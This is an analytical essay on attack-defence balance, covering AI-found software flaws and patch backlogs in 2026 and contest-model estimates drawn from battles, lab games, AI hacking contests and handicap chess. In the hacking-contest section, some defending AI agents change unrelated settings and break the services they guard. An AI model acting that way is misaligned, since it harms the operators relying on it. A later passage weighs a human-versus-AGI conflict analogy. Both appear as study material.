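Many defenders are slow to install software fixes (patches) that already exist. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them trailing-edge organisations. They also rely on old software and have too few security staff. The UK government found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

In 2017 the American credit-reporting agency Equifax began installing an urgent patch soon after its release but missed an old web application. Attackers broke in two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching. The WannaCry attack, also in 2017, hit hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

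Such organisations have often escaped attack because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. AI weakens this protection by making attacks cheaper. It also shortens the time between the release of a patch and attacks on those who have not installed it.

In the software-flaw model, if the defender's effort stays at 2 while the attacker's rises from 2 to 9, the expected number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 7.2 and does not fall as the attacker's effort grows further. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that AI will help defence in the long run by catching flaws before companies release new code. But it warns about the period before then, because organisations need years to replace old systems and attackers can act much sooner.

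### AI vulnerability discovery in 2026

AI made software flaws much easier to find in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Novices can find flaws too. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models and took six hours to find a real flaw in a plugin used by more than 40,000 websites.

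Fixing flaws has been much slower. Anthropic reports the flaws its models find in open-source software to the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for May on a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table compares them with the figures Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
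|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about 3 flaws a day. At that patching rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

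At most about 40% of the flaws reported by 22 May had a known patch in November, more than five months later, and that assumes every known patch was for one of those flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a much higher rate for Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software. Vendors fixed about 97% of the flaws it reported within the team's 90-day window, which was extended in some cases. The comparison is loose, because Project Zero reports far fewer flaws and sends many of them to large companies.

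Anthropic identifies the main constraint as people's capacity to check flaws, report them, and design and install patches. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Some unreviewed reports add to the maintainers' work. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service and rated another six as low severity.

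VulnCheck, a security company, is too harsh in calling the programme a failure because Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 of the 37,966 candidates as fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, and the main dashboard counts 629 patches. Much of the work is also invisible from outside, because the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (KIberblick's *Glasswing*, 2026).

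Those companies have access through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April to give selected defenders its Mythos model before general release. By June it had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was vetting defenders for a similar scheme. In October Anthropic replaced its programmes with three levels of access for different kinds of security work. It has also offered $35 million in credits to help open-source projects patch and strengthen their software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

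Early access gives defenders a head start. Suppose they find and fix 5 of 10 flaws before attackers begin to search. If defenders then find and fix another 4, while attackers find 4 of the original 10 at random, attackers can expect 0.4 usable flaws, compared with 2.4 if both sides had started together and found 4 each. This benefit depends on fixing the flaws before attackers have similar tools. If both sides find 9 of the 10 flaws but defenders have patched only one in eight of their finds, roughly the share in Anthropic's November figures, attackers can expect about 8 usable flaws, compared with 0.9 if defenders had patched everything they found.

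The open-source record therefore fits the phase in which growth favours attack. Defenders find many flaws but fix too few to approach saturation. Large companies may be further along, though the evidence is thin. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but fewer than half of the partners surveyed said how many they had patched. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. This shows that discovery surged, but not how many flaws remain.

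So far there has been no matching surge in attacks that use these flaws. Todd cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But the model depends on the number of flaws that only attackers have found, which a list of publicly known flaws cannot show. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks.

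Repeated searches that turn up mostly known flaws would be one sign of approaching saturation. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November. An entry counts as a duplicate only if it matches another of Anthropic's own finds, so the rise does not support VulnCheck's view that other people are finding the same flaws first. It could mean that Anthropic's models are starting to exhaust the flaws they can detect, or that one flaw often causes several different crashes.

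An earlier post by VulnCheck provides better evidence that separate searchers find the same flaws. It describes several flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, another company had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. If the flaws found by attackers' and defenders' tools overlap to the same extent, the phase that favours attack will be milder than the basic model predicts, provided that maintainers can patch what defenders find.

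## What battles, laboratory games and hacking contests show about the size of the advantage

Forecasting with any of these models requires values for the defence weight, b, and the decisiveness, r, which past results do not give directly. In the weighted Tullock form, the attacker's odds of winning are (kA/D)^r / b, so someone who knows only how large each side was and which side won can at best work out r and the fraction k^r/b. If attackers often win, defenders may have little advantage, or the attackers may have been better.

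### The three-to-one rule

A military rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (The Dupuy Institute, 2019) traces the rule to the American Civil War. In the US Army field manual FM 6-0, the rule means that a defender outnumbered three to one wins half the time.

If that is right and the troops on both sides are equally good, 3^r / b must equal 1, so b = 3^r. The rule implies a weight of about 1.7 if r = 0.5, 3 if r = 1 and 9 if r = 2.

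Other versions of the rule concern losses instead of victory, and The Dupuy Institute points out that they contradict each other. At 3:1, the attacker loses three times as many troops as the defender in one version, the same number in another and a third as many in the last.

The rule also depends on where one counts the troops. Suppose a front has ten sectors with one defending unit in each, and an attacker needs 3:1 to break through. The attacker can send three units to one sector and hold each of the other nine with a third of a unit, since the defender would also need 3:1 to break through there. That takes six units against ten. A smaller army can therefore break through even if it needs 3:1 in the sector it attacks, provided the defender cannot move reserves in time.

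In the 1980s, the 3-1 rule became part of an argument over whether NATO could hold off the Warsaw Pact in Europe. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on the rule, and the military analyst Joshua Epstein criticised its use, citing battle data from Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel. Mearsheimer questioned the data, Dupuy defended them in 1989, and the journal *International Security* then closed the exchange. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) summarises the dispute.

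The dispute was hard to settle partly because the underlying theory was weak. *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (Biddle, 1989) reviewed the literature and found little or no systematic theory that evidence could refute. One recurring idea was that the defender's advantage depends on how the defender uses its forces. On this view, a deep defence that counterattacks is strong, while a shallow, passive one gives the attacker opportunities.

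This idea goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, who called defence the stronger form of war. He argued that attackers lose strength as they advance, because they must guard supply lines and occupy territory. Eventually they have just enough left to defend what they have taken, and that is the defender's best moment to counterattack. His contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini thought that in a single operation the attacker almost always has the advantage. If Clausewitz was right, b rises as the attacker advances, and it depends on whether the defender has kept enough force to strike back.

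### Win rates by force ratio

The Dupuy Institute has since tested the Army's version of the rule on its own databases. Its post on the *752 Case Division-level Data Base* (2019) covers 672 engagements between 1904 and 1991 with known force ratios, and the table in the post lists 653 of them. The next table merges some of the published bands and adds the 243 earlier battles.

| Attackers per defender | Attacker wins, 1904–1991 | Same, without limited attacks | Attacker wins, 1600–1900 |
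|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 39% | 47% | 54% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 55% | 62% | 56% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 59% | 66% | 63% |
| 2 to 3 | 77% | 81% | 52% |
| 3 to 4 | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| 4 to 6 | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Above 6 | 95% | 94% | 67% |

In the twentieth-century data, attackers won more than half the time once they outnumbered the defenders at all, and about 70% of the time at just over 3:1. The Army's version of the rule is clearly wrong for these engagements.

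Fitting the weighted Tullock form to the published bands for 1904–1991, with the middle of each band as its force ratio, gives r of about 0.9 and b of about 1. If attackers had needed a 3:1 force ratio for even odds, b would have been about 2.7. At the fitted values, an attacker needs 11 or 12 times the defender's numbers for a 90% chance of winning, mostly because r is low.

The estimate of b depends on what counts as an attack. The Institute's third column leaves out 102 engagements from the Second World War, in which a large force may have sent only a battalion to probe the defences. Without them, b falls to about 0.75, which would mean a slight advantage for the attacker.

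Win rates also do not rise steadily with numbers. Attackers won less often at 4:1 to 6:1 than at 2:1 to 3:1. When asked about this kind of anomaly, Christopher Lawrence, who runs the Institute, said that surprise, terrain, air support and human factors also influence results, and that averaging them out would take a much larger database.

In the battles from 1600 to 1900, troop numbers hardly seem to affect who won. The same fit gives an r of about 0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although only 17 of these battles had a ratio of 3:1 or more. The Institute suggests that outnumbered commanders often attacked because they had better-trained troops, higher morale or a better position. At ratios between 2.5:1 and 3.5:1, defenders won only three of 12 battles. The Institute thinks the defenders arguably had better troops in all three, which include Buena Vista in 1847 and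 Inkerman in 1854.

Differences in quality can even reverse the expected pattern. The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) includes 51 engagements from the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 to 1973. Outnumbered attackers won 76% of their 17 engagements, while attackers with three to four times the defender's numbers won only one of six. With r = 1, the outnumbered attackers' record implies that each was worth about four defenders if there was no defender's advantage, or about 13 if b = 3, and the win rates fit both estimates equally well.

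### Wars between unequal powers

Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* examined 200 conflicts between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was far more powerful than the other. The stronger side won 71.5% of them.

Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the result for the stronger side, because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He includes a war only if the ratio is still at least 5:1. That threshold may overstate the imbalance. A state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its troops qualifies, because the product of the two ratios is about 10, or about 5 after halving.

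A win rate of 71.5% means odds of 2.5 to 1. If every war had a power ratio of exactly 5:1 and neither side had a built-in advantage, r would be about 0.6. Many of the ratios must have been higher, which would make r lower, at about 0.2 if the typical ratio were 50:1. Measuring strength by troops alone would raise the estimate, since a ratio of 3.2:1 gives r = 0.8.

The stronger side also won less often over time. The last column of the table gives the weight on the weaker side's effort that would produce each win rate if r were 1 and the power ratio were always 5:1.

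| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Implied weight for the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 0.7 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 1.3 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 2.7 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 5.2 |

By the last period, sides with a fivefold advantage in power did no better on average than their opponents. Either superior resources had stopped mattering or something else was offsetting them. Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends more on how the two sides' strategies interact than on their initial power. He also discusses political scientist Andrew Mack's argument that the weaker side often cares more about the outcome. In contest models, a side with more at stake commits more resources, so the stronger side may have used much less of its power than the ratio suggests.

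These figures are limited evidence about defenders, because "strong" and "weak" refer to power, not to who attacked, and the weak state sometimes starts the war. The sample also includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so it leaves out weak states that gave in without much of a fight. Including those cases would probably raise the stronger side's success rate.

### Statistical estimates of decisiveness

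Few researchers have estimated contest success functions from battles. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) does so for 315 European battles of the seventeenth century and 188 from the Second World War. The estimate for the earlier battles uses the number of troops on each side and adjusts for the army and the war. For the later ones, only the ratio of the two sides' estimated combat power was available. The formulas for required advantage give very different results for the two estimates.

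| | Seventeenth century (troop numbers) | Second World War (combat power) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of r | 0.70 | 3.42 |
| Chance of winning with a 2:1 advantage | 62% | 91% |
| Advantage needed for a 90% chance if b = 1 | 23 | 1.9 |
| b if 3:1 gives even odds | 2.2 | 43 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.5 to 0.9 for the earlier battles and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the later ones. Hwang infers that a slight edge in strength over the enemy was a tremendous advantage only in the Second World War.

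The change in measurement could also explain much of the difference in r. Troop numbers leave out weapons and skill, so differences in those look like luck and lower the estimate of r. A measure of combat power captures more of these differences, but it may push r too high if the historians who judged each side's strength already knew who had won. Fitting the model to the Institute's twentieth-century force ratios gave an r of about 0.9, much closer to Hwang's figure for the seventeenth century, which suggests that the measure matters at least as much as the era.

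The right value of r for a forecast therefore depends on what k includes. If k covers only an advantage in numbers or budget, an r below 1 fits the evidence better. If k covers everything that makes a side effective, a higher r may be appropriate, and a much smaller advantage would be enough to win reliably. Neither of Hwang's estimates measures b, because both compare armies without accounting for which one was defending.

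Hwang also tested whether the ratio of the two armies or the difference between them predicts the winner better. The test used a formula that covers both cases, with a parameter that equals 0 for Hirshleifer's difference form and 1 for Tullock's ratio form. For the seventeenth-century battles, the estimate was 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to about 1.5. This favours the ratio form, in which a fixed head start matters less as both armies grow. Hwang could not repeat the test for the Second World War because it requires the size of each side, not just their ratio.

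Consistent with this, Rotte and Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2002) finds that superior numbers remained important in battles from 1600 to 1973 despite changes in technology, but that leadership, morale and surprise also mattered.

### Why attackers' success rates do not reveal the defence weight

Attackers usually choose when to fight, and they prefer fights they expect to win. Suppose b = 3, r = 1, both sides make equal efforts, and four kinds of potential attacker are equally common, with k = 1, 3, 9 and 27. They would win 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time, respectively. If only those with at least a 75% chance attack, attackers win 82.5% of the battles that take place. An observer who assumed that the two sides were equally capable would conclude that b was about 0.2, a large advantage for the attacker.

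If better defences raise b to 9, only attackers with k = 27 still have a 75% chance of winning, so only they attack. The defence weight has tripled, but the attackers' success rate has fallen by less than eight percentage points, to 75%. The main effect is that half of the attacks no longer happen, and a database of battles does not record those.

Commanders also tend to send larger forces against stronger defences, which distorts estimates of r. Suppose r = 1, and attackers match the defender's numbers where b = 1 but bring three times as many where b = 3. They win half the time in both cases, so someone comparing force ratios with results would find no relationship and conclude that r was zero. This may be one reason why win rates in the Institute's data stop rising between 2:1 and 6:1.

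Jia and colleagues also note that researchers cannot observe effort, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers, casualties or money. Some important resources, including morale and intelligence, are hard to measure at all. Even counting soldiers involves judgement. Hartley (1990), in *Confirming the Lanchestrian Linear-Logarithmic Model of Attrition*, asks whether the count should include cooks, or reserves who never entered the battle. Random errors in these measurements tend to make the force ratio look less important than it is, and so bias estimates of r downwards.

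Effort can also change during a contest, because a side that is clearly winning may hold back and one that is clearly losing may give up. For this reason, Jia's study of professional basketball excluded games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, since coaches often rest their best players at that stage. He also excluded games near the end of the season, when some teams had nothing left to play for. Historians of war can rarely exclude such cases so cleanly.

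Jia and colleagues recommend finding an outside influence on effort, such as rainfall, that has no other effect on who wins. Even with good data, it can be hard to tell which formula is correct. Statisticians have compared two of the standard formulas, which differ only in the kind of luck they assume, and studies have disagreed about which one fits better. The choice matters most for very large advantages, which have few cases to check it against.

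A cleaner test needs contests in which someone other than the contestants decides who attacks and how strong each side is. Laboratory games, organised hacking contests, and chess games in which the stronger player starts without a piece all meet this condition.

### Attack and defence in the laboratory

The psychologists Carsten De Dreu and Jörg Gross have studied attack and defence with a simple two-player game, and they review the wider subject in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (2018). *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe* describes the rules. Each player receives 10 units of money, and the experimenter makes one the attacker and the other the defender. Both decide how much to invest in the conflict and lose whatever they invest. If the attacker invests more than the defender, it takes everything the defender kept. Otherwise, including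 in a tie, each keeps what it did not invest.

Attackers usually lose. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* found that attackers given a placebo won 22% of the time in contests between two groups of three. In *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict*, defenders held out in 75% of rounds when leaders had to communicate truthfully. If both sides had made equal efforts, these rates would imply a defence weight between 3 and 3.5.

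However, the two sides did not make equal efforts. De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues (2021), in *Political games of attack and defence*, report that people typically invest less often in attack than in defence, and invest less overall. The rules of the game may produce this result, since perfectly selfish and rational players would behave similarly. If both sides played that way, attackers would win only 32% of the time, according to calculations in the oxytocin study.

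In the two-player game, most of the defender's advantage comes from the prize, which shrinks as the defender invests more. An attacker who beats a strong defence gains little, so a large attack is rarely worthwhile. The tie rule explains little of the advantage. When players can invest any fraction of a unit, ties hardly ever happen, yet the attacker still wins only 37% of the time in equilibrium. The defender invests an average of 3.7 of its 10 units and the attacker 2.6, and neither invests more than 6.3.

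The solution also illustrates the problem of selection. The attacker invests nothing 37% of the time but wins 58% of the attacks it makes, so an observer who saw only the attacks would think the attacker had the advantage.

The rules do not explain everything, since attackers in the oxytocin study won 22% of the time, not 32%. The study of defence rhetoric found that members of attacking groups contributed less and were more likely to contribute nothing. Its explanation is that defenders have a stronger common interest, because they all lose if the defence fails. This advantage depends on the attackers being a group whose members can leave the work to each other, so an attacker with a single will would not have that problem.

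How people play also differs between versions of the game. De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues report that people on both sides generally invest much more than the equilibrium predicts, and often invest more than 6, which a rational player would never do. In the oxytocin study, both sides invested less than predicted. The experiments are good evidence that people defend more readily than they attack, but we can infer little from the exact success rate about contests with a different prize.

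### AI agents in hacking contests

In an attack-and-defence hacking contest, each team protects its own computer while trying to break into the other team's, which has the same flaws. If the same AI model plays on both sides, attackers and defenders are also equally capable, at least in general skill. Researchers can't be sure of this when they study battles.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agents started with much more information, because they had full administrator access to their own machines while the attacking agents had only their target's address.

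Each match had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at each task. Whether attack or defence did better depends on what counts as a successful defence.

| Result | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and the attacker never gets in | 15.2% |

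Defenders patched a flaw almost twice as often as attackers got in, a statistically significant difference. But some defending agents also changed settings unrelated to the flaw and disrupted the service they were supposed to protect. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept everything running, the success rates of attack and defence no longer differed significantly.

Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity and as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers. The sample is too small to establish parity. Under the definition that requires patching and full service, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

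The success rates for attack and defence also measure different tasks, not opposite outcomes of one contest. A defender can patch one flaw while the attacker enters through another. If the attacker fails, a machine can stay safe even though the defender did nothing. Attackers never gained access to 72% of the machines, but only 15% met the strictest definition of a successful defence.

If initial access counts as victory, the attacker's odds in a single contest are 13 to 33. With equal capability and effort, that implies b of about 2.5. But this estimate is based on counting every failed attack as a success for the defence, even when the agent ran out of time or could not get its tools to work. Human operators also sometimes had to redirect the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is much weaker than the models that found thousands of software flaws in 2026, and better attackers might need less than 15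 minutes.

The match records show little sign that patching kept attackers out. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders patched at least one flaw, and 5 of the 21 whose defenders patched none. Some patches may have come too late, and flaws that defenders can find easily are probably easy for attackers to find too. To measure b, the experiment would also need undefended machines to provide a baseline for the attackers' success rate.

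## Skill against a material handicap in chess

Handicap chess has a baseline, which the hacking contests lacked because nobody attacked undefended machines. Players earn their ratings in ordinary games with equal material, and the organiser then removes a piece from the stronger side. An observer can therefore measure skill and structural advantage separately, and neither player can wait for a more favourable contest. The stronger player, who starts without the piece, corresponds to an attacker facing a defender with a built-in advantage.

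### Elo ratings as a contest success function

The Elo system predicts a player's score from the difference between two ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If the attacker's rating is R_A and the defender's is R_D, then

Attacker's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_D − R_A)/400))

The Elo formula is Hirshleifer's difference form, with ratings in place of efforts. If we define a player's strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, the formula becomes the ratio form with r = 1, and the attacker's odds are the ratio of the two strengths. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1.

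A handicap worth H points has the same effect as lowering the attacker's rating by H, which divides the odds by 10^(H/400). The defence weight is therefore

b = 10^(H/400)

A handicap of 600 rating points corresponds to a weight of about 32, and one of 1,000 points to a weight of about 316. An attacker facing a handicap of H points needs a rating H points above the defender's to break even, and another 382 points to score 90%.

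The capability multiplier k measures only the attacker's odds in an even game. An attacker with k = 316 has odds of 316 to 1, but it doesn't necessarily think 316 times as well. Because r = 1 follows from our definition of strength, we can't use chess to learn how decisive other contests are, but we can use it to test whether a given structural advantage has the same weight against every attacker and for every defender.

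### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines, with pieces missing from the engine's side. titotal's rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3549, which would give titotal one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the results using the Elo formula.

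| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's win rate | Implied handicap in Elo points | Implied weight (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 2% | 1,770 | 27,000 |
| Two bishops | about 50% | 2,450 | 1.3 million |
| Queen | about 90% | 2,830 | 12 million |

These values are very rough because titotal played only ten games against Stockfish without its queen and about four without its bishops, and the Elo formula is unreliable for such large gaps in skill. In the rook games, titotal lost about 20 before drawing one and played about 30 more before winning one. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

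titotal's plan was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides exchanged all their bishops and knights, it would be 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. In the ratio form a fixed head start fades as both sides grow, and here the defender makes it count for more by shrinking both sides.

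The jump from 2% to 50% is larger than the usual piece values would suggest, since they put two bishops only one point above a rook. But the rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the material. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps develop handicap engines, gives values that suit the starting position better in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. If the f-pawn, which starts in front of the king's bishop, counts as 1, he puts a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. Two bishops then total 7, much closer to a queen than to a rook. Resources that a defender can't bring into play in time are worth less than a simple count of them implies.

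titotal was answering an analogy by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and concluded that some imbalance in resources is too great for any level of intelligence to overcome. By the same reasoning, a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't. titotal accepted that chess can't tell us what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict, where secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

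The experiment's main weakness is that Stockfish's developers did not build it to exploit weaker players. It looks for the move that does best against the best reply, so it passes up a trap that a master would see, even if an amateur would probably fall into it. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each move with equal probability can't be exploited, but also gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. Playing more paper would win more, at the risk of losing to someone who switches to scissors. An engine that starts a queen down is already losing against perfect play, so it risks little by playing for its opponent's likely mistakes.

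### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose developers have adapted it for handicap games. Early versions used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength without a queen at about 1800 in rapid games on Lichess, a free chess site. titotal's rapid rating on the same site was 1600, which would mean an expected score of about 24% against this Leela, compared with the 90% win rate against Stockfish. (titotal doesn't mention a time limit, and the lack of one would help the human.)

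Volunteers then trained networks specifically for handicap play. According to Kaufman and a colleague, Leela played between 100,000 and 500,000 games per network, a piece down, against networks that imitate human players. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports one match before this change and one after, in which Leela played without a knight against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March 2024, the version with contempt alone won two games, drew two and lost six against David Navara. In December 2024, the version with a specialised network won six, drew seven and lost one against Awonder Liang. Counting each draw as half a point, Leela's ratio of points won to points lost rose from 0.4 to 2.1, a gain of about 280 Elo points, though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 24 games at mixed speeds.

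The next improvement, introduced in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), changed how Leela searches. An ordinary search examines possible moves and replies, and visits the replies that turn out best more often. The longer it runs, the closer its simulated opponent comes to perfect play, and the more of Leela's own traps it rejects. With search-contempt, after a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes the share of visits each reply has received, and from then on picks replies at random in those proportions. The simulated opponent therefore stays fallible while the search for Leela's own moves goes deeper. The table shows how often Leela won without a queen against a fixed opponent.

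| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

At 800 positions, the new method multiplied Leela's odds by 2.5 with the same pieces and about the same computation. That is equivalent to 160 Elo points, close to the gain of about 150 that Joshi reports against people online. At 20,000 positions, the new method multiplied the odds by 13. With ordinary search, 25 times as much calculation made the results worse, so extra computing power made the engine more capable only when it had a realistic model of its opponent.

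Handicap engines may outperform ordinary engines partly for reasons that have little to do with human error. In the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that a side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He says that handicap engines also do better than normal ones against traditional engines, though probably by less than against networks trained on human games.

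### Slow games and fast games

Kaufman's Leela Chess Zero report, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, gives the best evidence on slow games. In November 2025, nineteen strong players competed against Leela at a chess club, with prize money for wins and draws. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed on home computers. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The next table compares this with other results.

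| Missing piece and speed | Opponent | Leela's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook, slow | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Rook, blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook, blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Knight, slow | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Knight, blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Knight, blitz | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 8 | 1 | 0 |

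Kaufman reported the Benjamin and Caruana results, both from January 2025, in posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman (2025) reported that players in the world top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 blitz games against the same version before Nakamura's knight match. He guessed that Nakamura would be about even with ten minutes plus five seconds a move.

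For slow games, Kaufman estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 (international master level, one title below grandmaster) to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600 (strong grandmaster level) with an extra knight. The knight estimate rests on less evidence, since Leela played only two such games in Jerusalem. The Benjamin match offers a rough check. Leela's score there implies a break-even rating of about 2430. The team added search-contempt a month later, and including the roughly 150 points it was worth online brings the figure to about 2580.

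In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a version of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela starts without its queen and the opponent starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that with three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and the only player to succeed was Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700. He won by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added over a minute to a three-minute clock. Leela's performance was over 100 points higher at the faster speeds, although most of the slower games came after players had gained some practice.

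In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves little because people make careless errors at that speed. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but doubted that titled players would play enough of them for a modest prize. His own figures suggest that Leela's results at rook handicap match those of a player rated about 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow chess, a gap of about 600 points.

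Most of that gap would exist without the handicap, because people play better when they have longer to think. Kaufman puts the usual difference between the two speeds at about 500 points. Only the remaining 100 or so, a factor of about 1.8 in the weight, would reflect better use of the extra rook, though the blitz and slow results come from different players and slightly different versions of Leela. More time helps the defender mainly by raising the defender's skill, and partly because Leela moves quickly whatever the time limit, so a slower game gives extra time only to the human. If Leela also used the extra time, search-contempt would let it benefit too.

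How much these results favour the attacker depends on what a draw is worth. Leela scored 44% against Benjamin but won only one game in eight. In Jerusalem it scored 71% and won 58%. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually repeated moves when it was still far behind. An attacker who has to win outright therefore needs more skill than a break-even rating implies.

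### Whether a better defender gains more from a handicap

In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates how much stronger a player must be to give up a knight and still break even. He bases these estimates partly on his many knight-handicap games with students.

| Weaker player's rating | Value of a knight in Elo points | Equivalent weight (b) |
|---|---|---|
| About 2400 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 1800 | 600 | 32 |
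| 1400 | 400 | 10 |
| 1100 | 300 | 5.6 |
| 900 | 200 | 3.2 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 | 1.3 |

Weak players often lose a piece by accident, so starting with an extra one makes less difference to them. If Kaufman is right, b depends on the players' skill as well as on the missing piece, since a knight multiplies the defender's odds by more than 300 for a master but hardly changes them for a child.

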